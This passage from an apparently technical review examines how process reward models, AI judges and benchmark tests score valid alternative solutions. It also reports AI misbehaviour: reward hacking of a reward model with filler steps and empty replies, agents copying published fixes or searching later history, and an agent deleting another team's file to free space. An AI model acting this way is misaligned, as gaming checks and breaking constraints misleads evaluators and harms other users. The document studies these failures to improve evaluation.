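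The table shows scores for the best PRM in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the best model overall, o3-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a critic. Each score is a simple average over the error types within a pattern.

| Pattern | What the step does | Average position of the first error | Qwen PRM | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | restates or abstracts the problem | step 1.5 | 60 | 65 |
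| Decomposition | splits it into subproblems | step 3.0 | 57 | 65 |
| Regather | collects relevant facts and principles | step 3.1 | 59 | 67 |
| Deduction | derives a conclusion from a premise | step 5.4 | 71 | 79 |
| Verification | checks and corrects earlier steps | step 6.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Integration | combines earlier conclusions | step 7.2 | 79 | 81 |

Li and colleagues suspect that training data contain too much deduction and too little of rarer patterns such as decomposition. That would fit the idea that PRMs do worse on patterns that are rare in their training data, but the researchers did not measure how often each pattern appears. Another possible explanation is that the three weak patterns are also the ones where the error comes early (third column of the table), and the Qwen PRM tended to report errors later than they occurred. Some of the apparent difficulty with decomposition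 may therefore be difficulty with early errors in any pattern.

The study also found PRMs with opposite biases. The Qwen PRM judged 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of wrong steps correctly, while Skywork-PRM-7B judged 22.7% and 93.0% correctly. The Qwen PRM would probably accept most unusual steps, sound or not, and Skywork would probably reject most steps, unusual or ordinary. Even the Qwen PRM could misjudge long solutions. If its errors were independent, it would mark at least one step as wrong in 54% of correct eight-step solutions.

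Math-Shepherd's PRM tended to flag correct early steps as wrong. Its sampled labels may be the cause, because a completer starting from an early step has most of the solution left to generate and so more chances to fail. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Planted errors give only indirect evidence about how a PRM scores valid alternatives. They show whether it catches a mistake in a decomposition step, whereas invariance requires that it give a sound decomposition the same score as equally sound work of another kind. A PRM could miss every bad decomposition and still score all the good ones fairly. The study reports accuracy on correct steps only for all the patterns together, so its results can't show whether PRMs score correct steps of different kinds equally. The six patterns are also types of step, and a single solution usually contains several of them, so two proofs by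 different methods might have the same sequence of patterns. One fine-tuned model wrote all the original solutions, and requiring GPT-4o's approval may have removed some valid but unusual ones before the test.

### Too much credit for plausible mistakes

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, argues that the main fault of PRMs is that they accept too many wrong steps. On PRMBench, another test of step-level grading, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones. The paper attributes this partly to training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, though only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, so a model that accepts nearly every step will agree with most of the labels.

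The PRISM training method gives a process reward model (PRM) a correct and a wrong step from the same point in a solution and trains it to score the correct one higher. This cut the share of wrong steps the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

Agrawal and colleagues think this is a good trade, and they support it with a theorem about best-of-*N* selection. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *a* the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. If the checker picks at random among the answers it accepts, then as *N* grows the chance of picking a right one approaches

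*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The theorem covers two special cases of this formula. When *m* is zero but *a* is not, there is a ceiling below 100% that more samples cannot raise. When *a* is zero and *m* is below 1, the limit is 100%, so rejecting right answers only increases the number of samples the developer needs.

But real PRMs both accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and the wrongful rejections then lower the ceiling too. Suppose 30% of answers are right and the checker accepts half of the wrong ones. The ceiling is 46% if it accepts every right answer. If it also rejects half of the right answers, the ceiling falls to 30%, which is no better than choosing at random. The theorem also uses a single *m* for all right answers, but *m* could be far above its average on a problem that only an unusual method can solve.

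Two details of PRISM's training could affect unusual methods in particular. Most of its roughly 220,000 training pairs are made by moving a later step of a solution to an earlier point and labeling it wrong because it comes too soon. The paper's example is a solution that states the root of a quadratic equation before doing the simplifications. That label is fair when the solver has skipped the reasoning, but a solver who spots the factors immediately can also state the root early. PRISM also discards pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step above the correct one, because they are considered too hard to learn from. This would remove any pair in which the PRM scored a plausible mistake above a sound but unfamiliar step. The study doesn't break down the extra rejections by method, so they may be unrelated to either detail.

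A PRM can both overrate wrong steps and underrate sound ones, because its labels depend on how well the completer handles each method. A completer that handles a method well can repair a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so the wrong step gets a good label. When it handles the method badly, it can fail even after a sound step, which then gets a bad label. Ding and colleagues saw signs of both errors with the stronger Qwen completer, which missed errors mainly on questions it could usually solve. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a continuation succeeded only because it revised the step in question, and if so, doesn't count that success. This reduces undeserved credit for wrong steps but doesn't correct the bad labels on sound steps that the completer couldn't build on.

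A reward model can also have a low average rejection rate but a high one for a small group of correct steps. Suppose 5% of the correct steps on PRMBench belonged to unusual methods and the Qwen PRM rejected half of those steps. Its overall rate would be 4.3% if it rejected only 1.9% of the other correct steps.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of style barely affected PRM scores, while PRMs often failed to detect corrupted logic. The stable scores are weak evidence that a PRM would score a different method fairly, because a restyled solution still uses the same method.

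### AI judges, rubrics and model answers

An AI judge's prompt often contains a rubric or a model answer, and either can reintroduce the problem of matching a single reference. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a math benchmark, human raters gave a solution 7 × *M*/*N* points for its reasoning, where *N* is the number of steps in a standard solution and *M* is how many of them the attempt covered. A correct solution that covered two of five steps would get 2.8 out of 7. The benchmark used these ratings to validate its automatic process score, which gave 66 of 996 correct answers 3 or less. The paper suggests that these were lucky guesses, but as with AgentLens's lucky passes, some could be good solutions that took another route.

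Other graders try to allow for different valid methods. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics problems, grades each step of the model's own derivation as correct, partly correct or wrong, without requiring it to follow the reference solution. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, keeps the rubric but instructs the judge to match the steps of a different valid method to rubric items with the same logical role. This should work when both methods involve the same difficulties, but a proof that avoids a difficulty may have no step to match to the rubric item for overcoming it.

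It is also unclear how closely judges follow such instructions. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Pro two rubrics for the same university-level proofs, one with an instruction to penalize advanced theorems used without derivation. The correlation with expert grades was nearly the same under both (0.69 and 0.67). They conclude that the model's own standards for a good proof largely overrode the instruction. An instruction to credit unusual methods might work better, since the judge is already lenient, but they did not test one.

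The most direct evidence of an AI judge marking down a different method comes from a university course. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared teaching assistants with a grader built on o3-mini, using 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem. They observed that the grader sometimes compared a student's work with the instructor's solution, which was included in the prompt, and gave a lower grade when the approach differed significantly, but they don't say how often. The grader was also harsher about errors in general and penalized students for omitting steps the course allowed them to skip. Graduate assistants agreed with undergraduate assistants on 87% of the grades for solution quality and with the AI grader on 67%, but it is unknown how much of this gap came from the students' choice of method.

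Removing the model answer from the prompt can make grading less accurate. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that without a reference solution or marking scheme, its AI grader scored proofs too high and had trouble judging how much progress a partial proof had made. The same paper describes an AI grader that penalized models for abandoning one approach and starting again with a valid proof, which they often do. Human graders marked the final argument, while the AI grader also counted the earlier errors and sometimes gave a fully correct proof a score near zero.

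Gonzalez and colleagues provide the largest comparison of AI judges with experts who were explicitly told to accept other methods. Five models attempted 272 problems, and the experts gave full credit to any logically complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference. Seven AI judges then graded the proofs. Their most common error by far was passing flawed proofs, at rates from 38.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick). The highest rate of rejecting valid proofs was 12.3%, for DeepSeek-V3.

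DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was nevertheless the closest to the experts', at 72.2% against 67.7%. It rejected 12.3% of the valid proofs and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones, and these errors largely cancelled out. A developer who checked only the overall pass rate would have thought it the best-calibrated judge. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that it rejected valid proofs because it could not generalize beyond standard proof templates, but this is a guess because they did not sort the proofs by method. In complex analysis, where several judges were harsher than the experts, they attribute this to the judges demanding explicit steps. They also acknowledge that their experts may have missed some valid non-standard proofs.

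Averaging a judge's repeated grades won't remove a consistent bias. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a model graded the same proof 16 times and gave it 7 points every time, while the human grade was 5. The model was too lenient here, but averaging would be just as ineffective if a judge consistently scored a method too low.

In agent evaluation, AI judges' preferences can become part of the benchmark itself. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge prefers the better of two agent trajectories. A panel of three AI judges decided which was better by scoring them. On planning tasks, redundant tool calls were the main fault in 53.9% of the rejected trajectories. Human annotators agreed well with one another on a sample of planning pairs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still,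 a call that one person considers redundant may seem a sensible precaution to another. If the panel undervalued a cautious way of working, a new judge would have to undervalue it too to get a good score.

None of these studies compares the scores that a PRM or an AI judge gives to correct solutions of equal quality that use different methods. Such an experiment from 2026 is hard to find, but *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) provides suitable material. It introduces ModeBench, a set of problems with several valid solutions, and checkers that confirm a solution is correct and identify which of the possible solutions it is. In two of ModeBench's domains, the alternatives are different ways to reach the same answer. Running a PRM on matched pairs of these solutions would be a much more direct test than planting errors.

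### Policies trained on step scores

Training can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. Agrawal and colleagues give the formula for a common training objective, which rewards high scores but charges the model for moving away from its starting behavior. At the optimum, the new probability of a step is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(*r*/*β*)

where *r* is the PRM's score and *β* sets the size of the charge. Suppose a model is equally likely to take a familiar step that scores 0.9 and an unusual but equally sound one that scores 0.5. With *β* at 0.2, the unusual step's share falls from 50% to 12%. With *β* at 0.1, it falls below 2%.

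*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that became more conservative when its training rewarded reasoning steps as well as correct final answers. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. One version added the average step score to the reward for a correct final answer, and another also rewarded each step separately. Both versions were less accurate than a model rewarded only for final answers, and their solutions became shorter, with fewer steps.

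The researchers attribute this to the PRM's labels. In a wrong solution, the steps after the first error rarely lead to the right answer, so the labels for late steps are mostly negative. The PRM learned to give late steps lower scores, and the model learned to avoid writing them. This would most hurt methods that need a long derivation.

Their remedy uses the step scores only to detect sharp drops. If the score falls by more than a set proportion from one step to the next, a correct answer receives less than the full reward. This avoids rewarding the model for short solutions, but it may penalize unfamiliar ones. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the penalty is half the reward. If a sound but strange-looking step lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of 44%, a correct solution would receive 0.5 instead of the full reward of 1.

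Cheng and colleagues observed the other typical result, a model that overproduces the kind of step its PRM scores highly. They first used the standard approach, which values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it. Their PRM gave high scores to steps of general thinking and correctly gave low scores to faulty solution steps. The model learned to exploit this by writing the thinking steps and never solving the problem. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

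Using the minimum future reward instead of the sum removed the incentive to pile up favored steps, and the average rose to 49.3. It also means that one low score sets the value of everything before it, which is appropriate if the step is wrong but not if it is only unusual. After 270 steps, the model began to exploit the PRM in another way, giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" that the PRM scored highly. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Training the PRM on human labels from PRM800K did not prevent the reward hacking.

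Other studies report the same gap between score and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saw rewards keep rising under existing PRMs while accuracy fell, and Tiwari and colleagues trained models that earned nearly perfect PRM scores on competition problems but got almost all of them wrong. In these cases, the PRMs failed to penalize bad work. None of the training studies tracked which valid methods the models stopped using. An experiment that did so would need a comparison model trained on final answers alone. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), which proposes extra reward for rare correct strategies, notes that reinforcement learning often narrows a model to one standard solution per problem anyway, so a loss of variety would not by itself prove that the PRM was biased.

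## Establishing which solutions are valid

A test for unfair scoring compares equally good solutions that use different strategies, so an evaluator first has to know which solutions are good. The evaluator can't use the process score to decide this. If "valid" meant "scored at least 70", every valid solution would have a high score by definition, and even a badly biased metric could look fair. A solution is valid if it meets the task's stated requirements and constraints, and the evaluator needs evidence of this that doesn't depend on the metric being tested.

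Evidence that a solution is valid can come from hidden tests, a check of the final state, expert review, or a comparison with an expert's result. All of these methods sometimes accept faulty work or reject sound work, and either error can distort the comparison between strategies.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 sound read-first repairs, half of which resemble the reference solution. A process check passes 40 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50, so the true pass rate for read-first repairs is 60%. If the hidden tests wrongly reject the 50 that don't resemble the reference, the evaluator sees only the 50 that do and calculates a pass rate of 80%. If run-first repairs also pass 80% of the time, the evaluator will miss a real 20-point penalty on read-first repairs. Conversely, if lenient tests accept many faulty read-first repairs, a fair check that fails them will seem biased against read-first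 work.

### Hidden tests that reject sound solutions

On a SWE-bench task, the agent sees the bug report and the code from before the developers' fix, but not the tests. Its patch must pass both the tests that failed before the original fix and pass after it, and the tests that passed all along, which check that the patch hasn't broken something else. These tests take little compute to run, and their results don't depend on how the agent reached its patch. But developers usually wrote them to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix may fail them.

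OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow because they enforced implementation details, and 18.8% had tests that were too wide because they checked for features the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

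One of the narrow tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complains that Pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints. If the code declares a parameter as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show that `a` is a string. The developers' test file imports `get_annotation`, a new function they wrote for their fix, which does not appear in the bug report. An agent could add the same logic to an existing function, or to a new one with a different name, and produce the diagram the user wanted. But Python would then raise an error when the test file imports `get_annotation`, and the patch would fail before any test in that file could check its diagrams.

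The audit's example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three separate bugs in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The tests therefore fail any solution that fixes only the described bug, whatever its design. The Pylint test poses a greater risk to comparisons between strategies because it accepts some correct designs and rejects others.

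A model can also pass a narrow test by remembering the original fix. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing the test shows that the model knew Django's history, but it is weak evidence that its solution was better than one with another parameter name.

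The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 often failed, not all 500. Choosing those tasks also selects for flawed tests, because a test that rejects correct patches makes a task hard to solve. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of how studies judge patches, note that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would take a representative sample. If OpenAI's reviewers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 solved those consistently, although it could have passed some strict tests by remembering the fixes. Tests that are too lenient could well be more common there, because a lenient test makes a task easier.

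OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The faults fell mainly into four categories.

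| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Rejects sound solutions |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Rejects sound solutions |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete solutions |
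| Misleading prompt | The prompt suggests the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Rejects solutions that follow the prompt |

The 30% is closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4%, because this time OpenAI didn't start from a sample of tasks that one model had failed. But the calculation assumes that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound, and the engineers didn't review those tasks. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

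Tests added to fix low coverage can also be too strict. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model had the reference patch as input, so a later step prompted it to find and loosen any test that depended on that patch's details. The researchers then inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 that still had new tests tied to the reference patch, and corrected them. The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original tests.

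Yu and colleagues call the 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests wrongly reject. Even after the correction, the 53 tasks (11% of all tasks) account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections (23%). Patches for these tasks may be faulty more often, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

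It can be hard to tell whether a solution is valid. One Django task asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to a string, and 25 patches that leave out the conversion fail a new test that uses a non-string password. Those patches would break on a numeric password, but whether the task required them to handle one depends on how broadly a reviewer reads the request.

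### End-state checks and stored answers

For tasks that don't produce code, an evaluator can compare the final state of a database or website with the expected state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise evaluators to accept every state that a successful agent could reach and to check that the agent hasn't changed unrelated parts of the system. For a flight booking, that would mean accepting any flight that fits the request and confirming that the agent hasn't cancelled another reservation.

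A correct final state can also be too easy to reach. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them all. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, can instead score agents too low. Websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since its release, which broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's measured success on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points.

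Rules that match an agent's answer or final page against a stored one miss many successes. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on five web benchmarks, and six experts labeled each one as successful or not. On a subset with two annotators, the labels agreed 89.3% of the time. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes counted by the benchmarks' own rules, but those rules recognized only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts considered successful. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name on its own.

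The rules also ranked the models differently than the experts did. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts judged the answers (42.3% to 33.3%) but lower under the rules (25.6% to 29.5%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 24.3 points under the rules, while Qwen2.5-VL lost only 3.8. This may be because some models answer in full sentences more often than others. If so, stating the required format in the task could fix much of the problem, and a wrongly formatted answer would then be a real failure.

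Using an AI judge instead of the rules mostly substitutes one kind of error for another. Among the judges Lù and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-4o had the best overall balance. It recognized 83.1% of the successful runs, but 30.2% of the runs it accepted were failures.

### Expert review and tolerance

An expert can recognize a sound solution that no test writer anticipated. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified to review agents' patches that had passed the tests. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It also mixed in the original human fixes, which serve as a control by showing how often reviewers reject work that the project once accepted. The maintainers would not have merged many of the agents' patches, but merging is a stricter standard than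 validity, since a maintainer can refuse a working patch over its style.

Experts also miss flaws. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed every candidate task to remove those with unfair tests, but they did not catch the flaws that the later audit found.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments on each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%). A rule that admitted only unanimously approved patches would exclude the other 71, many of which might be sound. The developers did not maintain the code, so they had no direct knowledge of unwritten requirements.

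Sometimes the task doesn't give enough information to determine whether a solution is valid. Wu and colleagues also discuss PatchDiff, a study that compared the behavior of 877 patches from agents with that of the reference patches. Its researchers found suspicious differences in 260 patches and inspected 77 of these by hand. They labeled 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The share of correct patches in this sample is therefore 5% if the uncertain ones count as incorrect and 71% if they count as correct. An evaluator who labels every patch either "valid" or "invalid" has to decide how to count the uncertain ones, and the labels don't show that decision.

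For numerical results, an evaluator can allow some distance from an expert's solution. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, did this for software that analyzes the movement of flies. Where they had correct labels, an agent passed if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − *ε*) × score(scientist)

so with a tolerance *ε* of 0.05 and a scientist who scored 0.90, the agent would need 0.855. Without labels, they treated the scientist's output as the reference and required that every value satisfy

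|agent's value − scientist's value| ≤ *ε*

They chose the tolerance, *ε*, in consultation with scientists. They also propose measuring how much two scientists' results differ on the same task, but have not tried this. For example, one scientist might find that a fly's foot stays on the ground for 80 milliseconds on average, while another, using a different valid method, gets 84. An agent that copied the second scientist's method exactly would fail if the tolerance were 2 milliseconds around the first figure, but pass if it were 4.

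This works best if the scientists use different methods. Two who trained in the same laboratory might agree to within half a millisecond, and a tolerance that small would reject other sound approaches. The two might also share a mistake. While preparing their tasks, Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in scientists' reference solutions that had survived peer review. They also advise against penalizing an agent for omitting a step that the scientist included but the task didn't require.

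### Routes that break the rules

A solution can pass every test and satisfy an expert reader but still be unfit for the comparison because of how the agent got it, most clearly when the agent found the original fix and copied it. Cursor, which makes coding tools, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 Max found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the runs in its study. In 9% of the runs, the model searched the project's bundled version history for the later change that fixed the bug. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that an agent with unrestricted use of the command line can do either unless the evaluator adds safeguards.

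Such a solution would mislead a study of strategies. It might look like an unusually efficient read-first repair, with little exploration and no failed attempts. If a process metric gave it a low score, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the metric is biased against short routes.

Other agents reach the goal by breaking a constraint. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from these tests, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have counted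 this as a success.

A route that nobody explicitly prohibited is harder to classify. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the task stated a rule and whether or not the model understood it, because an unintended shortcut stops the evaluation from measuring what it was supposed to. This is sensible for loopholes but risky for a study of unusual strategies, because an evaluator who expected the model to write a script reproducing a bug could say that reading the code instead violated the intent. The evaluator can limit that risk by writing down what is off limits before seeing any runs, in terms of information and permissions instead of methods. For instance, an engineer may well read a project's past changes to learn when a bug appeared, so the rule should prohibit only reading changes made after the bug report.

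Extra held-out tests are a poor way to detect cheating because a copied fix will pass them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes it easy for coding agents to cheat by hardcoding answers or editing test files, found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally, while an AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. NIST also uses AI reviewers to search trajectories for cheating. It gives them a rubric of known ways to cheat, examples of what to include and exclude, and a separate flag for unintended solutions.

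None of this will catch a fix that the model remembers from training, because the agent doesn't need to look it up. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. New or private tasks are safer for a study of strategies.

### Admitting a solution to the comparison set

These problems suggest a procedure that combines several kinds of evidence and keeps the process score out of all of them.

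1. **Write the standard first.** Before looking at any runs, list the task's requirements, its constraints and the information that agents may not use. Remove future changes from the project's history and block access to published fixes.

2. **Check the tests against the list.** Every test should correspond to a stated requirement or to existing behavior that the agent had to preserve. Loosen or remove the others. In the Pylint task, the evaluator would test the finished diagram instead of importing `get_annotation`.

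3. **Include failed runs among the candidates.** Send reviewers a random sample of solutions that failed the tests as well as ones that passed. Otherwise a sound solution that the tests reject can never enter the set.

4. **Screen the trajectories for violations.** An AI reviewer can search for copied fixes, edited tests and broken constraints, and a person should confirm each finding. The screeners should ignore whether the work was tidy or efficient, because judging that is the metric's job.

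5. **Have other people review the solutions blind.** At least two experts should judge each finished solution against the list without seeing the process score, the trajectory or the name of the model. OpenAI's reviewers on SWE-bench Pro similarly formed their own view before reading the automated analysis, but they saw the reference patch from the start. When the question is whether a different solution is sound, it is better to withhold the reference until they have recorded a first judgment. A few original human fixes, unmarked, will show how strict the reviewers are.

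6. **Record a grade and keep the doubtful cases.** Two valid repairs can differ in quality, so a later comparison needs more than a yes or no. Experts who disagree should explain which requirement they read differently. If that doesn't settle the matter, label the solution "uncertain" and run the comparison with and without such cases. Leave outcomes that appear only later, such as whether a patch holds up in use, for interpreting any gap that remains.

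## Sorting solutions by strategy

After collecting valid solutions, an evaluator needs to divide them by strategy. The choice of groups limits what any later test can find. If a metric penalizes proofs by induction, an evaluator who sorts solutions by length will notice the penalty only if inductive proofs are unusually long or short.

Two studies of mathematical reasoning define a strategy in similar ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts solutions in the same family if they share the decisive step that gives the argument its structure. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools (algebra or geometry), setup (an auxiliary function or direct substitution) or viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometry). Under either definition, a change of notation or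 level of detail doesn't make a new strategy. For a coding agent, the decisive step might be how it finds the cause of a bug.

Sometimes the metric scores the same behavior that defines the groups. In the paging example, the check fails every read-first repair by definition, so the evaluator doesn't need a statistical test and only has to decide whether the check belongs in the rubric. Sorting is more useful when the evaluator doesn't know how the metric scores each group, as with an AI judge's overall mark.

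### Why wording, length and tool names make poor groups

Correct solutions to the same math problem share a lot of text whatever their method, because most of them restate the conditions and set up the same quantities. Lee and colleagues found that on the median problem, the average word of a correct solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions. This shared text can hide a difference in method. Rewording can also make solutions with the same method look different. Small changes, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, were enough to push them further apart than solutions with different methods, both on a measure based on pairs of adjacent words and on one based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

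The researchers then tested whether five common measures could identify which of two sets of four solutions contained more distinct approaches. The measures did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two, but much worse when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four. One measure, Reasoning Path Divergence, first uses a language model to break each solution into steps, but in a comparison of pairs of solutions it did no better than counting shared word pairs.

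Length is also a poor basis for sorting, since it partly reflects task difficulty. Tool names are unreliable because an agent can use the same command to reproduce a bug or to confirm a fix, and two agents can search for the same function with different tools.

### A taxonomy fixed by experts

An evaluator can instead ask experts to list the strategies for each task. Yang and colleagues did this for 80 problems from three US mathematics competitions, using solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics. They sorted these solutions into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem. The set includes some problems with only one recorded solution but none that depend on a diagram.

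Each family of solutions is specific to one problem. In one problem, a child builds towers of 8 cubes from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one out, and the task is to count the possible towers. Solutions in the first family match each 8-cube tower to exactly one arrangement of all 9 cubes, which gives 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. Solutions in the second family count the towers separately for each color left out and add the results, 280 + 420 + 560. GPT-5.4 instead counted all 3⁸ colorings and subtracted those with too many cubes of some color. The study put this solution in the second family because, according to its notes, subtracting cases is equivalent to adding them. Another expert might reasonably have put it in a third family.

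Two pairs of people independently coded 30 of the problems. They agreed on 93.3% of their decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865. This figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because the coders often gave the same strategy different names and the researchers matched up the names before measuring agreement.

Four models then solved each problem under two prompts, one for a single solution and the other for several distinct strategies. The last two columns come from the second prompt.

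| Model | Accuracy with one solution | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 AoPS strategies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 184 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 46.1% |

Together, the models found 175 of the 217 AoPS strategies and added 50 valid ones that weren't in the collection, mostly in combinatorics and probability. The comparison favors the humans, since the AoPS list pools the work of many people while each model answered each prompt once. But more attempts closed only part of the gap, as the best model had found 39 of 55 AoPS strategies after three runs on 20 of the problems. An evaluator who wants unusual solutions should therefore collect them from both people and several models. The taxonomy also needs a "new" category, so that no one has to force those 50 strategies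 into families where they don't fit.

Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, labeled the 924 model outputs. They agreed on the strategy 85.4% of the time, and people settled the disagreements. People also checked a sample of 261 outputs on which the AI coders had agreed, and chose the same strategy for only 84.7% of them. Agreement between the AI coders therefore doesn't guarantee that a label is right. Validity was easier to judge than strategy. On a similar sample, people and the AI coders agreed on validity 99.6% of the time.

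Some of the agreed labels also look doubtful. In a problem about overlapping triangles, one solution splits the shared region into a central triangle and three side triangles. The final coding puts this solution under "geometric transformation", although the taxonomy has a family for cutting the region into standard shapes.

Errors like these can hide unfair scoring, especially of a rare strategy. Suppose 900 sound solutions use a common strategy and 100 equally sound ones use an unusual strategy, with true pass rates of 80% and 60%. If the sorter mislabels 15% of each, the "unusual" group will contain 85 unusual solutions and 135 common ones. The measured gap in pass rates will then be about 7 points instead of 20.

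### Clusters from an AI judge

Building a taxonomy takes a lot of expert time. Lee and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.2 the correct solutions to a problem and asked it to group them by approach. It grouped the solutions in batches of up to eight, then compared one solution from each group to decide which groups to merge. Clustering up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost about $7 per model evaluated. Early versions of the prompt produced too many groups because GPT-5.2 separated solutions that differed only in notation or in an extra check. The final prompt lists such differences and includes an instruction to merge groups when in doubt. This reduces needless splits, but it could merge an unusual strategy with a familiar one that resembles it.

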